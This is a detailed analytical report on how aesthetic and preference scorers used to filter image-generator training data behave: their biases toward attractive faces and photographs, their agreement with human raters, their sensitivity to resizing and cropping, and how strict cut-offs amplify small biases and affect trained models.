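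ImageReward may respond less to attractiveness because of how it was trained. Its annotators were told to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image fitted the text, whereas PickScore learned from people choosing the image they personally preferred. This fits the ranking study, where attractiveness mattered less under the fidelity instruction. But ImageReward also uses a different underlying vision-language model from PickScore and HPSv2, as Xu notes, so the instructions may not be the reason. ImageReward still isn't neutral about people, since it was one of the two models that ranked images of White people highest.

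### Do the results hold for real photographs?

Mannering and colleagues checked only one preference model, HPSv3, on unedited photographs, because the others were trained only on generated images. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the "attractive" label in CelebA-HQ and the beauty ratings in a second collection, SCUT-FBP5500. This means that attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

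The researchers also used a regression that gradually drops the weaker of the 40 CelebA-HQ attributes, and "attractive" lasted longest. This is not independent evidence, because the last attribute left in this kind of regression is always the one with the highest individual correlation.

The second collection, *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018), is useful because its labels came from different people than CelebA's. Sixty volunteers aged 18 to 27 rated 5,500 front-facing pictures of Asian or Caucasian faces with neutral expressions, taken mostly from the internet. A commercial company supplied CelebA's yes-or-no labels, and CelebA's creators did not explain how the company decided them.

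The source of the attractiveness labels can change the results considerably. Alvero and colleagues scored faces with three automated measures of attractiveness, including one trained on SCUT-FBP5500 and another on CelebA. The three correlated with one another at only 0.41 to 0.51. The SCUT measure slightly favoured faces from prompts for men, while the CelebA measure clearly favoured faces from prompts for women. HPSv3's similar correlations in both collections are therefore unlikely to be due to the quirks of one set of labels.

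People also disagree about individual faces. Two annotators who labelled 1,000 CelebA pictures for Wu and colleagues disagreed about "attractive" on 377 of them; coin tosses would have produced about 500 disagreements. Random errors of this kind usually make a correlation look weaker than it is, but shared prejudices do not cancel out. In photographs, White people scored on average 0.23 standard deviations higher than Black people on the SCUT measure, so a scorer that followed similar standards could favour White faces without responding to race directly.

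Celebrity portraits may not represent ordinary pictures either. *What is Beautiful is Still Good* (2024), a study of beauty filters, found that the halo effect levelled off for the most attractive faces. Beautifying 462 faces changed how intelligent and trustworthy they seemed, but the change was not significant among the 79 that were already highly attractive. If judgements of image quality level off in the same way, celebrity portraits could understate the effect of attractiveness in pictures of ordinary people.

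### What this means for data filtered by the LAION predictor

Mannering and colleagues treat the LAION predictor as a control because it was not trained on human preference data. But it was trained on human ratings, so a lack of human judgements can't explain its weaker response to attractiveness.

The contest ratings may explain part of this. *The Beauty of Capturing Faces* (Redi, Rasiwasia and colleagues, 2015) examined 10,141 portraits from AVA, the predictor's largest source of training images. The sitter's apparent age, race and gender had little connection with the portrait's rating. Technical features mattered more, and the sharpness of the right eye alone correlated with ratings at about 0.25. The study did not measure attractiveness, but if voters mainly judged the photography, training on their ratings would have done little to make the predictor reward attractive faces.

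The editing test does not rule out a modest preference for attractive faces. "Attractive" was not among the predictor's top five attributes, but the fifth had a correlation of −0.31, so the correlation for "attractive" could be almost as strong. Mannering and colleagues count ImageReward's similar figure of 0.30 as a bias. The predictor also tends to penalise edits in both directions, as Xu found with skin lightness. This could hide part of a preference, because a correlation measures only a steady rise or fall.

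The predictor may favour feminine-looking faces, although Mannering and colleagues see no pattern in its strongest attributes. Blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows, which generally make a face look more feminine, raised the score, while a moustache lowered it. This fits Taylor and colleagues' finding that captions mentioning women are over-represented among the highest-scoring images. "Pointy nose", the second-strongest attribute, is harder to interpret because Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed about it for 490 of 1,000 faces.

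Even a modest preference for attractive faces could matter if the filter is strict. Suppose the predictor's scores correlated at 0.3 with attractiveness among photographs of faces, and both followed a normal distribution. Keeping the top quarter of the photographs, roughly the share of LAION's images that score at least 5, would raise average attractiveness by 0.38 standard deviations. Keeping one in 3,800, the share that score at least 6.5, would raise it by about 1.1. With a correlation of 0.1, the increases would be 0.13 and 0.37.

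The predictor could also select attractive people indirectly. It gives high scores to professional-looking photographs, and professional photographers often work with models, so a filtered collection could contain unusually attractive people even if their faces had no effect on the scores. Scoring ordinary and professional portraits of the same people would help separate the effect of attractiveness from the effect of professional photography.

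## How reliable is a single aesthetic score?

An aesthetic score can be unreliable in several ways, each of which needs its own test. A model's scores may match human ratings but not other models' scores. The score may change when someone resizes, crops or recompresses the image. A score of 5.5 may not mean the same thing for a photograph as for a poster.

### Agreement with people

Baidu built its 1,000-image test set, ERIA-1K, to resemble the mix of images developers encounter in practice. About 55% are photographs, 23% are illustrations or anime, 11% are posters and other graphic design, and most of the rest are assorted web images. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* compares four scorers' ratings of these images with labels from Baidu's professional annotators.

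| Scorer | Rank correlation (SRCC) | Linear correlation (PLCC) |
|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ArtiMuse | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| UniPercept | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| ERNIE-Image-Aes (Baidu) | 0.74 | 0.76 |

Baidu's own model, a fine-tuned ArtiMuse, scores far higher than the others, but it was trained on the same kind of labels as those in the test. The rise from 0.43 to 0.74 may partly reflect more accurate scoring of quality in general, and partly a closer fit to Baidu's annotators and their method.

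Older photography benchmarks show how large such an advantage can be. *Unlocking the Essence of Beauty* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took scorers trained on AVA's contest photographs and tested them on AVA and four other collections. The table gives rank correlations.

| Scorer | AVA | PARA | Flickr-AES | AADB | TAD66K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
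| ArtiMuse | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Aes-R1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

ArtiMuse's correlation was 0.15 to 0.41 lower on other datasets than on AVA. If Baidu's model gets a similar advantage from being tested on data like its training data, that could account for much of its 0.32 lead over ArtiMuse on ERIA-1K. Testing Baidu's model on PARA or AADB would help show whether it does.

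Aes-R1, Liu and colleagues' own scorer, is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that writes a short critique before it gives a score. It averaged only 0.09 higher than the LAION predictor, which has 769 effective parameters on top of CLIP. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from 2025, averaged 0.55 without further training.

The LAION predictor does better on all five of these collections than on ERIA-1K. This may be because nearly half of ERIA-1K is not photography, but the raters also differed.

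It did better still in *EZCAM*, where version 1 of the predictor agreed with 88% of 1,609 human judgements about 120 images. ArtiMuse agreed with 87%, and another scorer, V2.5, with 81%. These figures are hard to compare with a correlation of about 0.3. If scores and human ratings jointly follow a normal distribution with correlation r, a scorer puts a random pair of images in the same order as people do with probability

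1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 60% for r = 0.31 and 77% for r = 0.76. Reaching 88% would take a correlation of 0.93, so the comparisons in *EZCAM* were probably much easier than random pairs from ERIA-1K.

Offerman compared the predictor's scores for 20 pictures of buildings with how much people liked them, and the results imply a correlation of 0.49. With so few images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.77. The predictor's scores stayed between 4.4 and 6.1, while people gave more extreme ratings.

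A model that minimises squared error predicts scores close to the average when it has little information about how people would rate an image, so an uncertain scorer normally has a narrow range. On familiar kinds of image, its scores spread only r times as widely as the ratings, where r is the correlation between the two. Few images reach 6.5 partly because few are good, and partly because the model rarely has enough information to predict a score that high.

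### Ratings and comparisons

Absolute ratings are quick to collect, but a rater's standards can shift. Someone who has just rated 200 dull product shots might give an ordinary landscape an 8, then give a similar one a 5 after 200 spectacular landscapes. Baidu calls this score drift and warns that it can make early and late ratings inconsistent even within a session. Drift mostly adds noise if the images come in random order, but it can raise or lower the ratings of a whole category if they come in batches of one kind.

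*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a collection of ratings for several kinds of image, reduces this risk by alternating between kinds in batches of about 30. It also shows 12 images of each kind twice to check whether people give them the same rating both times.

Baidu used paired choices to avoid this drift. It organized them as a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs images with similar records, because Elo ratings needed too many comparisons per image. For example, judging 1,000 images over nine rounds would take 4,500 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 499,500. With a perfectly consistent annotator, about two images would finish with nine wins, about two with none, and nearly 500 with four or five.

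Baidu turned the tournament results into tiers from 1 to 10. These tiers are relative, so a 7 means that an image did better than most others in its tournament. Each annotator judged a separate subset of images, so 7s from two annotators are equivalent only if their subsets were equally good.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judge 150 paintings. The same experts judged the same paintings in two ways, by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. The experts agreed more when they compared pairs. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts produce the same ranking and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. These values correspond to an average rank correlation between two experts of about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for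 ratings.

The comparisons involved 45,900 judgements, against 3,750 for the ratings. But Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons were still more consistent than ratings when they used equal numbers of each.

The experts compared paintings only within a category, so their choices could not show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore put the categories on a common scale, using paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on as fixed points. With these fixed points, two ways of converting the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.28 without them.

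Paired choices did no better than ratings in Offerman's experiments, but each participant judged only ten images, so their standards had little time to drift. Ranking did worse, with only 6 of 19 participants giving consistent rankings when they did it twice. The screen layout may explain this, because participants had to drag all ten images into order.

Comparisons also seem to help models. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, compare pairs of paintings, then trained it to predict scores derived from its own choices. Its average rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.50 to 0.71, without human labels in training. Training it on its own direct ratings raised the correlation only to 0.56. The model trained on comparisons beat ArtiMuse and came within 0.04 of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

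### Labels from one or two people

Noisy labels make even a perfect scorer look inaccurate. If two people's ratings correlate at r, the limit on a scorer's correlation with the average rating of k people is

√( kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

In *AUV-Bench* (2026), three professional designers rated user interfaces. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.33 for colour to 0.43 for layout. If these figures are treated as correlations, the highest correlation a model's scores could reach is between 0.57 and 0.66 with one designer's ratings, and between 0.77 and 0.83 with the average of all three.

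ERIA-1K may have a similar limit if only one annotator labelled each image. If Baidu's annotators agreed as well as Zhao and colleagues' experts did when comparing paintings, the limit would be about 0.86. Baidu's 0.74 would then be closer to the maximum than it looks. Correcting for the noise would raise the LAION predictor's 0.29 only to about 0.34, so noisy test labels don't explain its poor result.

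Random noise does less harm in training data. The LAION predictor learned its 769 numbers from about 429,000 images, so accidental high and low votes largely cancel out, but the effect of a rater's consistent tastes remains. If a volunteer who rated 3,000 images disliked purple, their low ratings of purple images would all push the predictor in the same direction. Ratings from more people would fix this, but more ratings from the same person would not.

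### Agreement between scorers

Two scorers can agree with people equally well and still disagree with each other. ArtiMuse and UniPercept both have a linear correlation of about 0.47 with the labels in ERIA-1K. Given only those figures, the correlation between the two scorers could be anywhere from −0.55 to almost 1. If their errors were unrelated, that correlation would be 0.22, and averaging their scores would raise the correlation with the labels to about 0.60. Averaging would not help if both scorers made the same errors.

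Combining scorers barely helped in *EZCAM*. A weighted mix of its three scorers agreed with 88.1% of the judgements, compared with 87.9% for the LAION predictor alone. Either the scorers failed on mostly the same comparisons or the mix relied mainly on one of them.

*Projecting Beauty* (2026) found almost no agreement between different kinds of scorer on 3D models of heritage sites and city scenes. Some scorers used text queries, while others were ordinary aesthetic models whose output the researchers projected onto the 3D surfaces. Point by point, the average of the text-based scores correlated with the other kinds at between −0.04 and 0.05.

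The text-based scorers did agree with one another, so agreement between similar models is weak evidence that they are right. The near-zero correlations may not apply to whole photographs, because the study scored individual points and first adjusted the text-based scores for object type.

### Resizing, cropping and compression

The LAION predictor takes a 224-pixel square as input, so a photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels has to shrink about 18-fold in each dimension. An eye 150 pixels wide shrinks to about 8 pixels, too few to show whether it was in focus. But sharp eyes were one of the features linked to high ratings for AVA's portraits.

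JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which become less than half a pixel wide when a large photograph is shrunk for scoring. Light compression should therefore barely affect the photograph's score. For the same reason, a developer can't use the score to tell whether a photograph is noisy or damaged at full size. Small web images shrink much less, so their compression damage is more likely to remain visible.

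The central crop also changes the composition. In a 3:2 photograph, a subject a third of the way across the frame ends up a quarter of the way across. A panorama three times as wide as it is high loses two thirds of its area. A developer who instead pads or squeezes the picture into a square could get a different score for the same file.

When cropping a picture changes its score, the change can be correct, because a crop can make the picture worse. *KonIQ-10k* (2019), a collection of quality ratings, reports that people gave lower ratings when a crop removed something essential, such as a face.

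Related measures are also sensitive to how developers prepare images. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) found that technical-quality measures performed differently on full-size and cropped images. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) found that the choice of resizing function changed FID, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones (lower is better). For a generator trained on compressed images, compressing its output improved FID from 4.00 to 3.48, even though compression discards detail.

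These measures don't score aesthetics, so they don't show how much an aesthetic score would change. Xu's blur test is more relevant. Softening portraits, in some cases by shrinking and re-enlarging them, lowered their LAION predictor scores but raised their PickScore scores.

A small change in score can determine whether an image near the cut-off is kept. Merchant and colleagues kept images that scored above 4.73, and their counts suggest that roughly 3 million of their 39 million images scored between 4.73 and 4.83. A resizing method that lowered every score by 0.1 would remove all of them.

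### The same score for different kinds of image

An image that scores 5 is in the top half of the Metropolitan Museum's Greek and Roman art but the bottom half of its European paintings, according to the medians that Taylor and colleagues calculated. People may like the paintings more, but it would take human ratings of the same images to tell how much of the gap in scores between the departments is justified.

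A single correlation can hide this problem. Suppose people and a scorer rate three posters and three photographs as follows.

| Image | People | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Poster A | 2 | 4.2 |
| Poster B | 3 | 4.1 |
| Poster C | 4 | 4.0 |
| Photograph A | 5 | 6.2 |
| Photograph B | 6 | 6.1 |
| Photograph C | 7 | 6.0 |

The overall rank correlation is 0.54, higher than UniPercept's on ERIA-1K. But the scorer matches people's preferences only in ranking these photographs above these posters. It ranks the images within each kind in exactly the reverse order, so a developer who used it to pick the best posters would get the worst ones.

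Conversely, a scorer can rank images well within each category but score whole categories too high or too low. Selecting within categories, as Baidu does, would avoid most of the harm from that error. Baidu's correlations for ERIA-1K are calculated across all categories together, so they don't show which type of error lowered the older scorers' results.

### What accuracy is worth when selecting images

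A linear correlation can be converted into the improvement that a filter brings. Measure scores and human ratings in standard deviations from their averages. If both are normally distributed with correlation r, images with a score of z have an average human rating of r × z. Keeping the top share p of images then raises the average human rating by

gain = r × φ(c) / p

where c is the cut-off and φ(c) is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the top 10%, c is 1.282 and φ(c) is 0.1755, so the gain is 1.755 × r. The table uses the linear correlations from ERIA-1K and gives the gains in standard deviations.

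| Images kept | LAION predictor (r = 0.31) | ArtiMuse (r = 0.47) | ERNIE-Image-Aes (r = 0.76) | Perfect scorer (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.84 | 1.25 | 2.03 | 2.67 |
| Top 10% | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| Top 50% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Top 90% | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

A gain of 0.55 moves the average from the 50th percentile of human ratings to about the 71st, and a gain of 1.33 moves it to the 91st. About 22% of the images in the LAION predictor's top 10% would also be in the top 10% by human rating, compared with 52% for Baidu's model and 10% for a random choice. These estimates are probably too high for Baidu's model, which had an advantage on this test, and may be too low for the LAION predictor on photographs.

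A weak scorer is more useful for removing bad images than for choosing the best. Suppose people rate excellent images two standard deviations above average and poor ones two below. With r = 0.31, keeping only the top 10% of images by score would lose about 75% of the excellent ones. Removing the bottom third, roughly what Merchant and colleagues did, would lose only 13% of the excellent images and remove 57% of the poor ones. A developer with 39 million images can accept that loss. With r = 0.76, the same filter would remove 95% of the poor images and almost none of the excellent ones.

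The worst web images may be even easier to catch than this calculation implies, because a colourless page of small print looks nothing like a good photograph. But 83% of the images Merchant and colleagues removed scored in the band just below the cut-off, where bad pictures are hardest to tell from ordinary ones.

The calculation also assumes that the scorer's mistakes are spread evenly across all kinds of images. If they fall mainly on one kind, such as abstract paintings, even a mild cut-off can remove most of the good examples of that kind, and a larger starting collection would not change the proportion lost.

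## How are the scores used to build training sets, and what does that change in the model?

Developers usually apply an aesthetic score more than once. They train image generators in stages, starting with low-resolution versions of a very large number of images and moving on to higher-resolution versions of a more select set. Many tighten the aesthetic filter as training progresses. The timing probably affects what the model loses to filtering. Li, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, found that generators learn to compose scenes mainly at low resolution. A filter that starts late is therefore less likely to leave gaps in what a model can depict, but it selects the last images to influence how the model's pictures look.

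### Filters that tighten during training

Alibaba filtered the data for its Qwen-Image generator in seven stages. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), filters for blur, brightness and saturation started in stage 2, but the aesthetic filter did not start until stage 5, when training moved to a resolution of 640 pixels. In stage 7, Alibaba sorted the images into a hierarchy of categories and kept only the most attractive, highest-quality images in each.

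*JoyAI-Image* (2026), a report on another generator, gives a minimum aesthetic score of 3.0 for the first pre-training stage and 4.6 for the next two. The developers later added ArtiMuse, keeping images that scored above 60 for continued training and above 65 for an annotation stage. Since Baidu found that ArtiMuse overrates black-and-white photographs, this step may have raised the share of such photographs in the data.

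Fine-tuning sets are even smaller and more selective. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a set of about 650,000 images that had to meet minimum scores for aesthetics, composition, subject clarity and several other qualities.

Some developers set a single cut-off for the aesthetic score. *MONET* removed images that scored below 5.0 or were smaller than 512 by 512 pixels from its two largest web sources, which left about 91 million of 2.8 billion. It also included 19 million Flickr photographs without applying an aesthetic cut-off. Merchant and colleagues combined a cut-off of 4.73 with filters for brightness and text, which together reduced their collection from 39.1 million images to 19.1 million.

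A cut-off can also be chosen to reach a target dataset size rather than a standard of quality. *Public Domain 12M* (2024), which presents a collection of public-domain images, dropped the bottom 50% by aesthetic score for one version and the bottom 90% for another, to match the sizes of two older datasets.

Even a very low cut-off can remove mainly one kind of image. *BlendFusion* describes a dataset of computer-rendered views of 3D scenes, from which the developers drop images scoring below 3 on the LAION predictor. The views average 4.50 with a standard deviation of 0.94, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, the cut-off removes about 5% of them. But it would remove under 2% of the views of an outdoor city scene, which average 5.04, and about a third of the views of a classroom, which average 3.22.

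### Sampling weights and improvised scorers

The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* describes how Baidu uses aesthetic scores to sample training data across 10,000 categories. A category's aggregate score helps set its share of the data, and the scores of individual images affect which ones appear most often within that category.

Dividing the data into categories stops common subjects from crowding out rare ones, but weighting the categories by aggregate score partly undoes this. If the scorer underrates posters in general, posters appear less often in the training data, even if it ranks them accurately against each other. Baidu does not give its formula, so the size of this effect is unknown. If two equally large categories averaged 4 and 6, weights proportional to those averages would make the higher-scoring category supply 60% of the images instead of half, and weights proportional to their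 squares would make it supply 69%.

Tencent's developers also use aesthetic scores for more than excluding low-scoring images. *WeLM-Image* describes using the scores to build training data mixtures with different balances of quality and coverage.

Some recent scorers were not trained on aesthetic ratings. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) used SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP, to compare each image with short descriptions of attractive and unattractive pictures. The better an image matches the attractive descriptions relative to the unattractive ones, the higher its score. One of the attractive descriptions is "a beautiful high quality photograph" and another begins "a professional photograph". Paintings and diagrams match these less well, so the scorer's definition of beauty favors photographs.

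For *Intern Lumina U2*, the developers had a vision-language model place each image in one of four score bands: 0–25, 26–50, 51–75 or 76–100. They then averaged the bands, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, to get a continuous score. If each band counts as its midpoint, an image with a 60% chance of the third band and a 40% chance of the fourth scores 0.6 × 63 + 0.4 × 88 = 73, just below the cut-off of about 74.

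The aesthetic cut-off removed fewer images than the earlier filters in this pipeline. The published counts for its two photograph sources imply that about 54 million images went in. Rules about missing or illegible text and poor matches to the prompt removed 22 million, and the aesthetic cut-off removed roughly 7 million of the rest.

### What developers disclose

The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes its data pipeline at length but names neither the aesthetic scorer nor its cut-off. *HiDream-I1* (2025) names a LAION model as its scorer but doesn't give the cut-off. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) adds that the filter is meant to maintain a range of realistic, artistic and design styles. A single cut-off for all styles would work against that aim, because the LAION predictor's scores differ so much between styles.

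| Report | Scorer | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|
| *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* | ERNIE-Image-Aes | Sampling weights, formula undisclosed |
| *JoyAI-Image* | ArtiMuse in later stages | Above 60, then above 65 |
| *Intern Lumina U2* | Vision-language model | Top 70% |
| *MONET* | LAION predictor | 5.0 or higher, two largest sources only |
| Merchant and colleagues | LAION predictor | Above 4.73 |
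| *BlendFusion* | LAION predictor | 3 or higher |
| *HiDream-I1* | LAION model | Cut-off undisclosed |
| *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | Undisclosed | Cut-off undisclosed |

These gaps limit what outsiders can check. Taylor and colleagues could audit the LAION predictor's selections because LAION released both the predictor and the selected collection. Baidu has released ERNIE-Image-Aes, so anyone can see which pictures it rates highly, but outsiders cannot see which images from Baidu's internal pool the sampling favoured. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, even the training data is undisclosed, according to *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026), an audit of generated faces.

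### How a strict cut-off enlarges a small bias

Suppose two groups of images are equally common and their scores have normal distributions with the same spread, but one group averages 0.2 standard deviations higher. The difference would be hard to see by comparing pairs of images, because a random image from the favoured group would outscore a random one from the other only 56% of the time.

Let t be the cut-off, measured in standard deviations above the lower group's average, and let Φ(t) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t. The filter then keeps images from the favoured group R(t) times as often as images from the other group:

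R(t) = (1 − Φ(t − 0.2)) / (1 − Φ(t))

| Cut-off (t) | Lower group kept | Favoured group kept | Ratio | Favoured group's share of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 57.9% | 1.16 | 54% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 21.2% | 1.34 | 57% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.58 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.26% | 1.89 | 65% |

The ratio grows because a normal curve falls by a larger proportion with each step towards its upper end. Among images that score exactly t, the favoured group outnumbers the other by a factor of exp(0.2t − 0.02). This factor is close to 1 at the lower group's average and rises exponentially as t increases.

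The same gap would affect the two best-known LAION subsets differently. Keeping only images that score at least 5, roughly the top quarter of a collection, would favour the higher-scoring group by a factor of 1.29. Raising the cutoff to 6.5, which keeps one image in 3,800, would increase that factor to about 2.1. A bias too small to notice in a sample of ordinary images can therefore double one group's representation relative to the other's in a fine-tuning set.

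Differences in spread can matter more than differences in averages. If two groups have the same average but one group's scores are spread 10% more widely, a cut-off 3 standard deviations above that average keeps that group's images about 2.4 times as often. Scorers tend to give a narrow range of scores to images they have little information about, so unfamiliar kinds of picture could be scarce at the top even if their average score is normal. To find out what a filter does, an auditor needs to count the images on each side of the cut-off the developer used.

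Score-weighted sampling affects the proportions much as filtering does, but it doesn't delete any images. If an image's chance of selection doubles with each standard deviation of score, the favoured group appears 2^0.2 = 1.15 times as often. The weighting also raises the average score of the training images by 0.69 standard deviations. A filter that keeps the top 57% gives almost the same increase and ratio.

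Using several scorers can compound the bias. If two scorers each favour a group by a factor of 1.34 and are otherwise independent, applying both filters favours it by 1.34 × 1.34, or about 1.8. Applying the same scorer a second time at the same cut-off would change nothing. Most real pairs of scorers fall between these cases because they partly agree.

### Do models trained on filtered data do better?

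Li and colleagues at Amazon compared models trained on a billion web images with models trained on a filtered set of 250 million. The filters removed unattractive, duplicate, small and sexually explicit images. Filtering raised the data's average score on the LAION predictor from 5.00 to 5.33. It raised the average score of the images the models generated from 5.07 to 5.20, about 40% as much.

The filtered model followed its prompts about as well as the unfiltered one on TIFA, a benchmark that uses a vision model to answer questions about each generated image, such as how many dogs it contains. But TIFA covers only about 4,550 different elements, while filtering cut the number of different nouns in the captions from 3.9 million to 1.2 million. Many of the lost nouns may have been misspellings and product codes, and any smaller dataset would contain fewer different nouns. Still, a model could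 lose the ability to draw many rare plants or local dishes without scoring lower on TIFA.

The rise in aesthetic score is also circular evidence, because the same scorer is used to select the training images and to evaluate the model. Filtering out low-scoring images leaves a larger share with the features that raise scores, including shortcut features, and a model trained on those images will tend to reproduce them. If blurred backgrounds raised scores, for example, a model trained on the filtered images would generate more of them and score higher, whether or not people liked its pictures better.

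The 0.13-point gain may also correspond to only a small increase in human ratings. LAION's published counts imply that scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the gain is about 0.2 standard deviations. If the predictor's correlation with human ratings were 0.31, as it was on Baidu's test set, that gain would correspond to an increase of only about 0.06 standard deviations in human ratings.

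The result was reversed on two other scorers in the same study, HPSv2 and CLIP, where the unfiltered model's images scored higher. Li and colleagues found that this model tended to generate pictures with meme text, which raises scores on both measures. Their explanation is plausible, but it also shows how much the ranking of the models can depend on the scorer.

*MONET* compares two 4-billion-parameter models trained on equal amounts of data, one on 103.8 million random images from the original sources and the other on the finished dataset. The second did better throughout training on prompt-following, caption similarity and aesthetic score. Using equal amounts of data makes the comparison fairer, but the finished dataset had also gone through duplicate removal, watermark filtering and recaptioning, and it included generated images. The aesthetic cut-off may therefore have contributed only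 a little to the result, and the aesthetic measure is again circular.

### When filtering makes a model worse

Filters that seem harmless can remove a useful skill from a model. For the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), researchers trained two copies of an early model, one on 1.18 billion web images and one on the 513 million that passed an additional filter. The filter set limits on size, shape, brightness, saturation, level of detail and watermarks, among other properties, but included no aesthetic scorer.

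| Measure | Without the extra filter | With the extra filter |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench (higher is better) | 82.42 | 82.41 |
| GenEval (higher is better) | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| OneIG (higher is better) | 0.436 | 0.348 |
| OneIG, text only (higher is better) | 0.524 | 0.118 |
| FDR6-LAION (lower is better) | 2.41 | 3.22 |

Most of the drop in OneIG came from worse text in the images. OneIG averages five scores, one of which measures how well a model renders text. That score fell by 0.406, which accounts for 0.081 of the 0.088 drop in the average. The two models were almost equal on the other four scores combined.

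FDR6-LAION measures how closely a model's pictures resemble a reference set of real images. If the reference images come from LAION, as the name suggests, the measure favors the model trained on the broader LAION data, whereas aesthetic scores favor the filtered model. The researchers warn that the measure may be unfair when training sets differ. They also trained only one model on each set.

This experiment did not test an aesthetic filter, but one might do similar harm, since the LAION predictor gives low scores to images full of text. The MOSS-Image developers responded by keeping more data. They removed duplicates and AI-generated images but kept pictures with watermarks, blurry faces or compression damage, and described these flaws in the captions. A model can then learn what a watermark looks like without adding one to every picture.

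The harm from heavy filtering in *LACON* also suggests that what a filter removes matters at least as much as the average quality of what it keeps.

### Alchemist's alternative to aesthetic scorers

Fine-tuning may tolerate much stricter selection, because the model has already learned what most things look like. In *Alchemist*, Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025) selected 3,350 images from a pool of about 10 billion. Ordinary filters for safety, size, duplicates and quality first reduced the pool to about 300 million. The researchers then used an image generator to choose among these.

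The researchers' method uses cross-attention, the part of a generator that links each word of a prompt to regions of the picture. They added noise to each image and had the generator process it along with a fixed list of words, such as "complex", "aesthetic", "cinematic" and "blurry". For each word m and each cross-attention layer l, they recorded N(l, m), the overall strength of the layer's response to the word.

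To find out which responses mattered, they rated 1,000 images by hand and divided them into a better group and a worse group. For every combination of layer and word, they counted how many pairs of one better and one worse image gave the better image the stronger response. They kept the combinations with the highest counts and added up their responses:

score = Σ N(l, m), summed over the chosen combinations

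The generator therefore supplies the features, but the choice of those 1,000 images and the taste of the people who rated them determine what the selector rewards.

Startsev and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on the 3,350 images, then fine-tuned the same five versions on equally large sets chosen in other ways. One set contained LAION images scoring at least 6.5. For another, conventional models of aesthetics, technical quality and visual complexity replaced the generator-based selector. Three trained annotators compared the resulting pictures. The table shows how often they chose the Alchemist model's pictures, as a range across the five versions.

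| Alchemist compared with | Match to prompt | Aesthetics | Complexity | Freedom from defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49–57% | 57–69% | 67–81% | 41–56% |
| LAION images at 6.5 or higher | 47–49% | 56–60% | 72–78% | 45–57% |
| Conventional selection | 78–94% | 46–63% | 46–59% | 62–79% |

The models tuned on conventionally selected images came close to the Alchemist-tuned models in aesthetics and complexity, the qualities the conventional selectors measured, but did much worse at matching the prompt and avoiding defects. The researchers did not compare them directly with the original models. However, the Alchemist-tuned models matched prompts about as well as the originals did, so conventional selection probably made the models worse at matching prompts.

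Startsev and colleagues suggest two reasons: the complexity model gave overcrowded pictures high scores, and the strict cut-offs distorted the range of content. The second reason fits the threshold calculation, since choosing 3,350 images from 300 million means keeping about one in 90,000. At that cut-off, if two kinds of image were equally common but their average scores differed by 0.2 standard deviations, the higher-scoring kind would be selected about 2.4 times as often.

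Models tuned on high-scoring LAION images matched their prompts at least as well as models tuned on Alchemist did, so aesthetic scores do not always damage prompt-following. Their pictures were, however, less attractive and much less complex. The harm in this result seems to have come from the particular combination of conventional models, or from how strictly the researchers applied it.

Alchemist's selection also favors some styles over others. Its developers excluded minimalist pictures and those with heavy background blur because they seemed to help training less. Excluding blur reverses the bias toward blurred backgrounds that Krea found in the LAION predictor, but excluding minimalist pictures would also remove a plain, uncluttered poster. When the developers loosened the criteria to include about 7,000 or 19,000 images, annotators preferred the aesthetics of the original 3,350-image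 version in 52–75% of comparisons.

Startsev and colleagues report no noticeable loss of diversity, judging mainly from examples. But one automatic measure, the distance between generated pictures and a reference collection, worsened for SDXL after Alchemist tuning, rising from 73 to 97, although it fell for the other four models.

### The missing test of style and demographics

No published study appears to have trained two models that differ only in aesthetic filtering and compared the styles or people in their pictures. The claim that these filters make generators favour certain groups or styles is therefore an inference from evidence that scorers favour some images, that filtering changes the data, and that models tend to reproduce what they learn from.

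Taylor and colleagues' audit covers only the data, not what a model trained on the selected images would generate. The Amazon comparison gives some evidence that changes in the data affect the outputs, since a rise in the data's average score partly carried over to them. But this doesn't show that a change in the data's demographic makeup would also carry over, and the filters in that study removed several kinds of image at once.

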